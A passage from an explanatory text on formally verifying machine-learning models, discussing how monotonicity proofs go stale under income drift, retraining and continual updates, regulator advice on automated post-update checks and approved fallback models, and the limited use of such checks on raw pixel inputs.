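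Some results stay valid longer than others. A proof that a fixed model is monotonic still holds when the economy changes, because it covers all instances within the stated ranges. But if inflation pushes incomes above the highest value in the formula, the proof no longer covers every applicant. The weighted frequency of a feature changes as soon as different people apply, even if the model stays the same. The user's expectations can also become outdated, for instance if a new law makes a type of debt less risky.

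A proof covers one particular set of trees or weights, so it does not carry over to a retrained model. This is a practical problem for models that adjust themselves continually. The Prudential Regulation Authority warns that many small changes can add up to a large one, and that checking such a model every six months may not be enough. Kumar's checks on single boosted models took about a second each, so a bank could run checks of this kind automatically after every update and block the new version if one fails. The Authority also suggests keeping an approved fallback model ready. The fallback should have passed the same checks, so that the bank keeps its guarantees when it switches models.

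The checks are less useful when users have no expectations about individual features, such as the pixels of a scan or single words in a letter. A doctor may expect that a larger tumour never lowers the estimated risk, but has no view on whether the risk should be monotone in the 37th pixel. Researchers answered such questions for every pixel of the compiled digit network, but users had no expectations to compare the answers with. The checks become useful again if another program first turns the scan into a few measurements, such as the tumour's diameter, and the classifier uses only these. The proof then covers the classifier, but not the program that measured the tumour.
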